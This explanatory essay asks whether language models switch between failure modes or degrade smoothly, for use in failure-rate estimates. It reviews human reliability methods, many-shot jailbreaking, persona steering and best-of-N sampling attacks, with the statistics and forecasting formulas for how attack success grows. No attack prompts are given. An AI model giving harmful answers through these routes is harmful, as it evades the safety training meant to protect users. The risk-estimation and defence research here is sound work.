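# Do language models fail in distinct modes or degrade gradually? The evidence and what it means for failure-rate models

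## What it means for a model to switch or to degrade

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. It draws each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. People use these models to answer questions and to run as agents, which work through a task over many steps and call other software. Observers describe failures in both uses in two ways. In some accounts, the model appears to switch to a different kind of behavior, such as complying with a request it refused before, dropping its usual persona, or getting stuck in a loop. In others, the success rate gradually falls as tasks get harder or longer.

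The difference matters to anyone estimating a failure rate, which is the probability that a model or agent fails per request, per step or per unit of task length. Any estimate should include the unit, because an agent that fails on 1% of its steps will fail at least once in about 40% of fifty-step tasks. That figure assumes that steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption.

Testers measure a model's failure rate on particular prompts, at particular lengths and with particular tools, but people then use the model under other conditions. To estimate the rate under those conditions, an analyst has to assume how it varies wherever data are missing. If the model degrades gradually, the rate changes continuously with difficulty, length or context, so the analyst can interpolate from a handful of measurements and, with less confidence, extrapolate. If the model instead has regimes, meaning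 distinct ways of behaving that it can enter and stay in for a while, each regime has its own failure rate. The analyst then learns very little about one regime from a thousand tests in another, and also needs to know how often the model switches between them.

### Two templates from human reliability analysis

Engineers faced this problem earlier with people. Human reliability analysis, much of it developed for nuclear power, estimates the chance that an operator makes an error under given conditions. Its methods include a template for modeling switching and another for modeling gradual degradation.

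In the basic version of Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM, 1998), the analyst rates nine working conditions, such as the adequacy of the organisation and the quality of crew collaboration, and counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it. These counts determine which of four control modes applies, and each mode has its own band of failure probabilities per action. *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) gives the bands as follows.

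| Control mode | How the operator picks the next action | Probability that an action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | With enough time to weigh wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | By planned procedure, with some improvised deviations | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | From surface features of the situation, or habit | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Haphazardly | 0.1 to 1 |

The other template starts from a base rate and multiplies it. In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Bell and Williams (2016) describe and update in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, the analyst picks one of nine generic task types and then applies any of 38 error-producing conditions. Unfamiliarity with the task can multiply the rate by about 17, and ill health by about 1.2. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009)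 works through an example in which the base rate for restoring a system by following a procedure is 0.003. Multiplying that by 1.8 for inexperience, 6 for a technique opposite to the usual one and 3.4 for misperceived risk gives 0.11. SPAR-H, a related method for US nuclear plants, has just two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and eight factors.

CREAM also has an extended version, and that one multiplies. Bedford and Bayley could therefore set the two templates against each other on the same inputs, across all 31,104 possible combinations of conditions. In fewer than 1% of combinations did the multiplied rates for all 13 types of error fall inside the band of the selected mode. If one picks a combination and an error type at random, the rate lands in the band almost 70% of the time. The main cause is simple. Among errors of observation the base rates differ by a factor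 of 70, and the conditions scale them all alike, while the scrambled band spans only a factor of 10. Knowing the mode, in other words, does not fix the failure rate, because the task still matters inside it. The bands also overlap: a measured rate of 0.05 fits tactical and opportunistic control equally well, so a rate alone cannot identify a mode. (Hollnagel offered his numbers as plausible, not definitive. The comparison later appeared in a journal as Bedford, Bayley and Revie (2013), in *Screening, sensitivity, and uncertainty for the CREAM method of Human Reliability Analysis*.)

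The multiplying template has better empirical support. Bell and Holroyd describe a trial in which thirty practitioners, ten of them using HEART, estimated error rates for thirty tasks whose true rates the organisers knew. The estimates correlated significantly with the true rates. Bell and Holroyd found no empirical validation of CREAM and its generation of methods as of 2009, but CREAM's modes do have some support. In *Testing Hollnagels Contextual Control Model*, Stanton et al. put teams in charge of a simulated energy distribution system and could reliably sort their behaviour into the four modes. The teams also moved through the modes in order, so the switching was more gradual than the word suggests.

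### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Multiplying probabilities has an obvious defect, which is that the product can exceed 1. HEART's users then simply write down 1. SPAR-H's later worksheet has a neater remedy, as Bell and Holroyd report. With p for the base rate and k for the product of all the factors, the adjusted rate is

p′ = kp / (1 + p(k − 1)).

This rule can be rewritten as p′/(1 − p′) = k · p/(1 − p). The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of failure, so the factors multiply the odds, which have no upper limit. At low rates the change hardly matters, and HEART's example above would come out at 0.10 instead of 0.11. With a base rate of 0.05 and the same factors, plain multiplication gives 1.84, which HEART would cap at 1, while the odds version gives 0.66. In a review for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, staff of a US national laboratory examined the case for combining some factors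 by probabilistic sum and others by plain addition.

Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 0 at a rate of 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about −6.9 at one in a thousand, and a factor k adds ln k to it wherever it starts. Evidence adds up on this scale for the same reason. Now let a condition x vary continuously, say the length of a document, and let each unit of x add the same amount b to the log-odds. Then

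p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where a is the log-odds at x = 0. This is the logistic curve, an S shape that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest at 50%. Getting from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/b units of x. If b is 0.1 that means 44 units, a long slope; if b is 10 it means less than half a unit, and the curve looks like a cliff. The law is the same in both cases and nothing in it switches.

Even with a moderate slope, a tester can mistake a gradual rise in failures for a threshold. Suppose that b is 1, the failure rate starts at one in a thousand, and the tester makes twenty attempts at each setting, with settings one unit apart. The first three settings will probably show no failures, but by the eighth, about half the attempts fail. The tester may well report a threshold somewhere in between.

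### A steep response

An "abrupt" change in behaviour can mean three things, and each needs a different observation to establish it. One is the cliff just described, where a continuous curve rises or falls quickly over a narrow range of the input.

A small experiment in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a sharp boundary in the input. The researchers gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", replacing T with a different integer each time, and sampled 10,280 short outputs per integer. At every point between two neighbouring integers, they compared the outputs for the three integers below with those for the three above. They scored each comparison from 0, if the two sets were indistinguishable, to 1, if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small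 model with additional training to follow instructions, the score peaked clearly around 42 and stayed fairly flat elsewhere. A chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B also showed the peak, but the base models, which lacked that extra training, did not.

The flip at 42 is correct behaviour because the right answer changes there. The score measures how the output changes, regardless of accuracy. A model that always answers "True" would have a flat score because its outputs never change, yet its failure rate would drop from 100% to zero between 42 and 43. An abrupt change in output and an abrupt change in failure rate can each occur without the other, and only the change in failure rate belongs in a risk estimate.

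Arnold and colleagues also found a jump with a more mundane cause. When the prompt was a bare number, the outputs of Pythia, a family of openly available base models, changed sharply between 2020 and 2021. They trace this to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. They call all such jumps "phase transitions", a term from physics that is also used for sudden changes during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, places the term under learning dynamics. The training sense doesn't apply to failure rates in use, which concern a finished model whose weights no longer change.

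How steep the response looks depends partly on the temperature, a setting the user controls. A model assigns each candidate token a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. With only two candidate answers, the log-odds of "True" over "False" equal the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. Suppose the score difference rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the input changes. The probability of "True" then rises from 27% to 73% at temperature 1, and from under 0.01% to over 99.99% at temperature 0.1. At temperature zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the probability jumps from 0% to 100% when the score for "True" passes the score for "False", however smoothly the scores change.

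To distinguish a steep but continuous response from a discontinuity, a tester can sample many outputs per input at a temperature above zero and use progressively smaller steps between inputs. If intermediate inputs produce intermediate rates and the log-odds fall on a line, this suggests a continuous curve. If a jump keeps its full height however small the steps, this suggests a real discontinuity. The 42 experiment cannot distinguish the two because it used only integers and pooled three on each side.

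### A mixture of cases

A model that fails on 5% of requests may have a 5% chance of failing on each one, or it may always fail on the same 5%. Retrying a failed request can help in the first case but not in the second. A population of tasks, prompts or runs with different failure rates is a mixture, and its average doesn't show how those rates differ.

Averaging over tasks can hide switches. Suppose there are two large sets of tasks, and each task can be set to any difficulty from 0 to 10. In the first set, each task has its own limit, and the model always solves the task up to that limit and never beyond it. The limits are spread around 5 so that the share of tasks with a limit above difficulty x is 1/(1 + e^(x − 5)). In the second set, tasks have no limits, and the model solves each task with that same probability on each attempt. Both sets produce the same smooth average success curve.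 Telling them apart requires repeating the same task at the same difficulty, because only the second set can give mixed results.

| Difficulty | Average success, both populations | Two attempts at one task disagree, fixed limits | Two attempts at one task disagree, intermediate chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 0% | 21% |
| 4 | 73% | 0% | 39% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 27% | 0% | 39% |
| 7 | 12% | 0% | 21% |

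Real tasks presumably sit between these extremes, each with a fairly steep curve and its own midpoint. Averaging curves with different midpoints produces a flatter curve, so a gentle average slope is poor evidence that single tasks degrade gently. Evidence of a mixture comes from running the same agent on each task several times and finding that per-task success rates cluster near 0 and 1 while their average is in the middle. With only a few runs per task, some clustering occurs by chance, so the analysis has to account for it.

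### Persistence within a run

A run that has started to fail may go on failing. Suppose that two agents each fail on 10% of their steps. The first fails independently at each step, so its streaks of failures last 1.1 steps on average. The second fails 70% of the time after a failed step and one time in thirty after a successful one, so its streaks last 3.3 steps on average. This persistence is the closest of the three to what people mean when they say that a model has switched, and the idea of a regime requires it.

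Clustered errors alone do not establish that a model has switched modes. Bedford and Bayley point out that in CREAM, different tasks are independent only once the analyst has fixed the conditions. A bad shift produces many errors from one shared cause, even if no error causes the next. Similarly, an agent given a hard task will fail at many steps, and a tester who pools hard and easy tasks will see clustering that comes from the mixture. SPAR-H allows one error to make later ones more likely, with dependence ranging from zero to complete. HEART does not model dependence between errors.

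Language models allow a cleaner test than operators do of whether a failure affects later steps. The weights stay fixed within a run, so anything that carries over from one step to the next must be in the text the model reads back or in the files and systems the agent has altered. A tester can hold the task constant and compare the failure rate after a failed step with the rate after a successful one at the same point. They can then edit the record, removing a failure or inserting one that did not happen, and let the run continue. If the failure rate on later steps changes with the edit, the failure itself affected those steps.

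## Many examples in the prompt: a threshold or a smooth accumulation of evidence

Language models can pick up a task or a manner of answering from the prompt alone, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, after ten English words that each come with a French translation, a model will usually translate an eleventh without being asked.

Testers can check whether a model switches abruptly or changes gradually by adding examples to the prompt one at a time, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how often the model follows the examples instead of its default behaviour.

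### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that hundreds of examples of unwanted behaviour can shift a model's answers towards that behaviour, although a handful usually cannot. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes tests with up to 256 examples. The share of harmful responses from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 rose once the number of examples passed a certain point.

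That sounds like a threshold, but it looks less like one on a finer measure. A model assigns a probability to every possible response, including responses it almost never gives. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 for a certain response and about 4.6 for one with a 1% chance. Anil and colleagues found that this quantity falls as a power law in the number of examples n, which Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, write as

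C · n^(−α) + K.

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K sets its floor. With C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, each fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-likelihood. The probability of the response rises smoothly, with no threshold, from 2% at one example to 14% at four, 37% at sixteen and 61% at sixty-four.

Anthropic's researchers saw the same kind of law on harmless tasks, so the curve seems to come from in-context learning in general rather than a particular gap in safety training. In newer models, the effect still rises steadily as the number or share of such examples grows. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports this for several models that take images as well as text. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) reports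 it for Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, but not for GPT-OSS-20B, which kept refusing.

Performance eventually stops improving as examples are added, and it can decline. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests whether models can infer an altered rule of arithmetic from examples, GPT-5 improved steadily and levelled off at around 32 examples. Llama 3 8B rose slowly to 32.7%, then dropped sharply after 128 examples. All the models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) improved, peaked and declined, with a steep fall beyond 900 examples. A formula that always rises with the number of examples, n, therefore needs an upper limit on n. Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of each model's context window, the maximum length of text it can take in, for much the same reason.

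### Prior odds plus evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models these curves with four fitted parameters. It assumes two competing concepts. Concept c is the behaviour in the examples, such as answering as a narcissist would, and c′ is everything else, including the language model's usual manner. Before any examples, the language model assigns c a small prior probability. Bigelow and colleagues call this a belief, but the formulas use it only as a probability.

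Bayes' rule then says how a prompt x changes the odds. In logarithms it is a sum:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better c explains the prompt than c′. If every example fits c and contradicts c′, each should add the same amount of evidence, so the total should grow in proportion to the number of examples N.

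The power law suggests that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, N. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes evidence proportional to n^(−α), so later examples count for less when α is positive. The total from N examples is then approximately γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. Every example counts in full when α = 0, but when α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

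The remaining term comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for answers that match a persona and subtract the average for answers that do not. This gives a direction, and they add m times that direction to the activations at one layer while the model runs. If the model represents the persona as a direction, as many researchers assume, steering changes the log-odds of c by a fixed amount per unit of m, whatever the prompt contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) has a related result for a simplified network, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength, which is also an addition on the log scale, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

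Putting the pieces together gives

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here a is the effect of one unit of steering and b is the prior log-odds. (The letters follow the paper, so b is now a starting point and not a slope. An earlier equation there writes the sign differently; this is the form that the researchers fit.) The logistic curve turns the log-odds into a probability. The two concepts are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

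N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Bigelow and colleagues call N* the crossover point, and it is the nearest thing in the model to a threshold.

### A crossover spread over a fourfold range

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that without steering the log-odds are √N − 6 and the crossover is at 36 examples. The table also shows what happens when steering shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction.

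| Examples in the prompt | Steering away from c (a·m = −2) | No steering | Steering towards c (a·m = +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Without steering, the probability rises from 12% to 88% between 16 and 64 examples. When it is at 50%, one more example raises it to 52%. A tester who tried only 4 and 100 examples could not tell this gradual rise from a sudden jump.

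Bigelow and colleagues describe distinct phases across steering strengths and example counts, with sudden and dramatic shifts at the boundary. In their formula, the boundary is the line where the log-odds are zero. Moving a·m from −2 to +2 always adds 4 to the log-odds. With no examples, that raises the probability from 0.03% to 1.8%, which few testers would notice. With 36 examples, the same change raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

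### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model cannot score well by always agreeing. The researchers tested 25 different numbers of examples in the prompt, from 0 to 128. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they drew 100 random prompts and averaged the probability the model gave to the matching answer. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona.

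They then predicted the averages at steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and observed crossover points at 0.97. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also did well on a task without a persona, in which a model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news (0.96). It did somewhat worse on traits that models already lean towards, such as an interest in science (0.87).

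These correlations are impressive for four parameters, but they are a weak test of the formula. Each held-out block covered only two or three neighbouring steering strengths, and the fit had already seen all 25 example counts at the other strengths. The formula therefore mostly had to interpolate, and it was not tested on predicting results for long prompts from short ones. Many of the averages are also on long plateaus near 100%, where any S-curve with roughly the right midpoint would fit. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error, so a formula that put every crossover at twice its true value would still score 1.

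For Llama-3.1-8B, the additive pattern held only for steering strengths up to about 3 on the three darker personas and about 1.5 on the two nihilistic ones. Well beyond that, the answers drifted to 50%, which is chance, even in very long prompts. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula is also a simplification because it includes only a target concept and its complement. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also raised or lowered its reading of anger in a story, and a two-concept formula can't represent that side effect.

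### Evidence that accumulates at different rates

Other researchers also use log-odds but assume the evidence grows differently. In Zhang and colleagues' simplest version, each example adds the same amount of evidence (α = 0). Dai and Patel fit the log-odds to the logarithm of the number of examples plus one, which grows more slowly than any power of N.

The choice of formula matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose that a tester finds the behaviour in 1.8% of answers at 4 examples and 12% at 16, and that all three formulas fit both points exactly. The crossover comes at 28 examples if evidence is proportional to N, at 36 if it is proportional to √N, and at 57 with the logarithm. At 64 examples the forecasts are 99.8%, 88% and 55%, respectively. All three curves are smooth, but a risk estimate based on one could be badly wrong if another were true.

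Fitting complete curves does little to show which account is right. Arora and colleagues compared four laws on seven instruction-tuned models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using multiple-choice tests, personality questionnaires and requests that models should refuse. The laws were the power law, a variant with an upper bound, a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, and a Bayesian law that weighs competing tasks much as Bigelow and colleagues weigh concepts. Their average errors, relative to the mean probability, ranged from 0.160 for the logistic to 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The laws differed more when used for forecasting on toy models trained on synthetic data. The researchers fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law,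 0.081 for the logistic and 0.114 for the bounded variant. This is some evidence for the Bayesian law, but only from toy models.

Counting examples is an approximation, because some examples affect the model more than others. Dai and Patel mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, in which the model helps with an ordinary request. The harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B more likely to refuse a harmful request at the end. Gemma's coefficient was −0.20 on the log scale, which means that 31 harmless examples halve the odds of compliance. Harmless examples had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and slightly raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B.

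A single example can also have far more effect than its share of the examples would suggest. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, which substantially reduces the success of attacks on several open and commercial models. If the formula of Bigelow and colleagues counted that refusal as one contrary example against 36 others, the probability in the illustration would fall only from 50% to about 44%.

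### Training can lower the prior or slow the evidence

Safety training could change either b or γ, with very different results. Anthropic's researchers found that a model trained to refuse such prompts still gave harmful answers, but only after more examples. Arora and colleagues found something similar when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but not the rate at which the model learned it from examples.

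Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result on the same model. They reproduced the power law, then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained a long run of bad examples followed by a proper answer. This flattened the curve itself, so that on three of their four data sets the bad response no longer became more likely as examples accumulated. On the fourth it still did, and they project that the trained model would start giving the bad response at about 256 examples, four times more text than it can take in. They tested only up to 48 examples, so this projection extrapolates the fitted line. In Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low at up to 128 examples. This may be another case of training that slowed the accumulation of evidence, though the developer has not published enough about its training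 to be sure.

The illustrative numbers show why a failure-rate estimate should separate the two effects. Lowering b from −6 to −12 moves the crossover from 36 examples to 144, and so does halving γ. With no examples in the prompt, though, the lower prior cuts the failure rate from 0.25% to about six in a million, while halving γ leaves it at 0.25%. A developer who tested only ordinary short prompts would see a very large gain from the first kind of training and none from the second. Past 144 examples, the model with the lower prior fails more often, and at 256 it fails 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the model that accumulates evidence more slowly.

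Lowering the prior also makes the change look more abrupt. The climb from 12% to 88% then runs from 100 to 196 examples, about a twofold increase, whereas with γ halved instead it still takes four times as many examples. If this holds in real models, better safety training that works by lowering the prior will make failures rarer and more like a switch, although the underlying law stays smooth.

### Two concepts or one sliding scale

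Measured this way, the response is steep but continuous. At intermediate numbers of examples, the probabilities are also intermediate, at least on average. The slope is slightly harder to see in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B starts to match a persona after only a few examples, so few whole numbers of examples fall on the slope.

The formula assumes two discrete concepts, but its success in fitting the data cannot show that the model contains two regimes. Each question has two possible answers, so one can write any probability of "Yes" as the odds of one concept against its complement. A system with a single continuous tendency to agree with the persona would produce the same logistic curve.

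The averages may also hide sharp crossovers that occur at different numbers of examples for different prompts. Bigelow and colleagues remark that their model fits the averages better than it fits the raw data, as one would expect if individual prompts varied a good deal. They have a probability for every prompt, so a histogram of the 100 values near the crossover would show whether they cluster near 0% and 100% or around 50%. The curve also gives the chance of one answer to one prompt, and doesn't show whether repeated attempts at the same request would fail independently.

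Two groups have studied the models' internal activations, and their results support different answers. Chen and colleagues took a fixed harmful request and projected the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B onto two axes that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With one bad example before it, the request fell among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. With sixteen it fell among the harmless ones, and with two, four and eight it fell in between, in that order. This favours a gradual shift over a threshold. The average position of a group of prompts would also move this way if a growing share of them jumped from one side to the other, but the intermediate groups would then split into two clusters, and Chen and colleagues describe no such split.

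Zhang and colleagues' model is closer to one with distinct regimes. Each mode has its own chance of a harmful answer, and the examples shift the probability of being in one mode or the other. To check that two modes exist, they collected activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under various prompts and fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters. They compared the fits by the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Two clusters scored 96,813, against 100,988 for one and 100,323 for three. The two-cluster fit is clearly better, but it does not establish a switch. The prompts differed in their examples, and presumably some responses were refusals and others were not, so the two clusters may simply reflect two kinds of text. A smooth but lopsided spread of points can also fit two bell shapes better than one. Stronger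 evidence for separate modes would be two clusters among responses to the same prompt, with a number of examples near the crossover.

Persistence is harder to judge, because the examples never leave the prompt. A model that still follows them ten answers later may be in a lasting state, or it may be responding afresh each time to the same text. The model's own answers also become part of the prompt, and if they count as examples, each matching answer makes the next more likely even under a smooth law. In the illustration, one matching answer in an otherwise empty prompt raises the chance of the next from 0.25% to 0.67%, though at the crossover it adds only 2 percentage points. Whether a persona drifts this way when nobody has planted examples is a separate empirical question. Researchers can test persistence by deleting the examples halfway through a run and, if the behaviour continues, deleting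 the model's own earlier answers as well.

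## Refusal and compliance over repeated attempts

Testers can exclude the effect of persistence by repeating a request in separate conversations. Nothing carries over between attempts, so they measure only how often the model complies.

This section covers harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse. When given the same request repeatedly, a model might always refuse or always comply, or it might comply with a probability between 0 and 1 that varies by request.

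### One request, both answers

Models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply with the same request. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), each model answered every request under five random seeds, the numbers that fix its random draws. At temperature 1, the models refused under some seeds and complied under others for 12% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0 the share was 5% to 12%, partly because of small variations in the computation and partly because the automated judge scored answers inconsistently. The models refused most of the remaining requests under all five seeds. However, five attempts can miss rare compliance, because a model with a 1% chance of complying with a request would still refuse all five times in about 95% of such tests.

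Repeated attempts draw harmful answers to many more requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. That figure is sensitive to scoring errors. If the scorer wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests that got only harmless answers.

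*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which draws 100 answers to each of 50 requests, suggests that refusal training may amount to "probabilistic suppression" of harmful answers. It also warns that the share of requests with at least one success in 100 attempts does not estimate the chance of success on a single attempt. An average over all answers does estimate that chance, but it does not show how the chance varies across requests. For example, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave coherent non-refusals in 4.3% of samples at temperature 1, on requests that it refused at temperature 0. That average could reflect a 4.3% chance on every request or a high chance on a few.

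### The power law of 2024

Observations from 2024 helped to settle which of these is closer to the truth. Hughes and colleagues put 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to several commercial models and one open model, up to 10,000 times each. They counted a request as successful once the model had complied at least once. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the law that fits the commercial models:

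−ln(share of requests that have succeeded) = a · n^(−b).

Here n is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants for each model. When most requests have succeeded, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests that the model has refused every time, so that share falls as a power law in n. The exponent b ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, so ten times as many attempts cut the left-hand side to between 55% and 32% of its previous value.

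In the fitted curve for GPT-4o (a = 3.64, b = 0.395), 2.6% of requests succeed on the first attempt, 45% are still refused after 100 attempts, and 9% are still refused after 10,000. If every request had a 2.6% chance of succeeding on each attempt, only 7% would still be refused after 100 attempts and practically none after 1,000.

### Two kinds of request

The puzzle is that no single request can behave like this. If a request has the chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that the model refuses all n of them is

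(1 − p)^n,

which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues resolve the puzzle by averaging over requests with different values of p.

Suppose that on each attempt, the model has a 50% chance of complying with any request in one half of a set and a 1% chance with any request in the other half, for an average of 25.5%. The table compares this population of requests with two others that have the same average. In one, every request has a 25.5% chance per attempt. In the other, the model always complies with 25.5% of requests and never with the rest.

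| Attempts per request | Still refused: half at 50%, half at 1% | Still refused: all at 25.5% | Still refused: outcome fixed for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 62% | 56% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 49% | 23% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 45% | 5% | 74.5% |
| 100 | 18% | about 0% | 74.5% |
| 300 | 2.5% | about 0% | 74.5% |

After one attempt, the three populations have the same share of requests refused. After ten, 45% of requests in the mixed population are still refused, compared with 5% if every request had the average rate. By then, almost all the requests with a 50% chance have succeeded, while most of those with a 1% chance have not. A tester who knew only the average rate would greatly overestimate how many requests succeed within ten attempts.

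If each request's outcome were fixed, the share of requests that succeed at least once would stay the same however many times they were repeated. The measured share rises substantially with more attempts, so most requests that look safe on one attempt have a small but nonzero chance of success.

### From two groups to a power law

A power law requires per-attempt compliance rates that spread continuously down towards zero, so two groups of requests are not enough to produce one. In the simplest case, the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of requests still refused after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after ninety-nine. Each request's chance of still being refused falls exponentially, but the average across requests falls as a power law with exponent 1.

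After n attempts, the requests still refused are mostly those with a compliance rate per attempt below about 1/n. How quickly that group shrinks depends on how many requests have very low rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average probability that a request is refused on all n attempts falls as n^(−b) for large n. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. An exponent b of 0.3 or 0.4 means there are many requests that the model almost always refuses.

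To check this against data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a rate for each request and fitted a curve to the spread of rates. One standard choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1),

with α and β as free parameters. (This α is unrelated to the one in the many-shot formulas.) Near zero it has just the shape that the theorem needs, with α as the exponent of the power law. If each request draws its rate from a beta distribution and then makes n independent attempts, the number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted scaled versions of this distribution and of a close relative of it. They needed the scaling because most of the populations had a maximum rate well below 1, such as 1% or 10%.

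The beta-binomial form also handles requests that succeed too rarely for their rates to be measured. A request that never succeeds in 10,000 attempts could have a rate of one in 20,000 or one in a million. The tester can still count such requests and choose the parameters so that the fitted distribution puts the same share of requests at rates too low to measure.

Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception. Its share of refused requests fell faster than any power law, although the chance of continued refusal on each request still fell exponentially. The model complied with all 159 requests at some point within the 10,000 attempts, so its requests lacked a tail of very low compliance rates. This is good evidence that the tail produces the power law, because the one model without the tail also lacks the power law.

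The evidence for the exponential on each request is weaker than it looks. Hughes and colleagues stopped after the first success, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Each request therefore contributed at most one or a few successes, too few to show that the chance of success stays constant across attempts. Independence between attempts mostly follows from the design, since the model starts each one afresh with the same weights. The same pattern appeared when models from the Pythia family attempted 128 mathematics problems, and there the researchers drew all 10,000 attempts per problem independently.

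### Some populations are nearly all-or-nothing

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the beta distribution's α and β to a small number of attempts per request, then use α to forecast the share of requests still refused after more attempts. If 30% of requests are still refused after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 30% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 12%.

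They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests in twelve set-ups, each combining a model, a source of attempts and an automated judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. The simpler method does worse because it assigns a rate of zero to any request that has not yet succeeded. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

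The fitted parameters are direct evidence on whether a model "either refuses or complies". Two of the set-ups used the same model (GPT-4.1-mini), requests and judge, and differed only in the source of the attempts. The last row of the table was measured, and the other rows were calculated from the fitted parameters.

| | α = 0.16, β = 0.44 | α = 0.99, β = 3.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success per attempt | 27% | 20% |
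| Requests with a chance below 10% | 55% | 34% |
| Requests with a chance from 10% to 90% | 34% | 66% |
| Requests with a chance above 90% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Two attempts at one request disagree | 15% | 27% |
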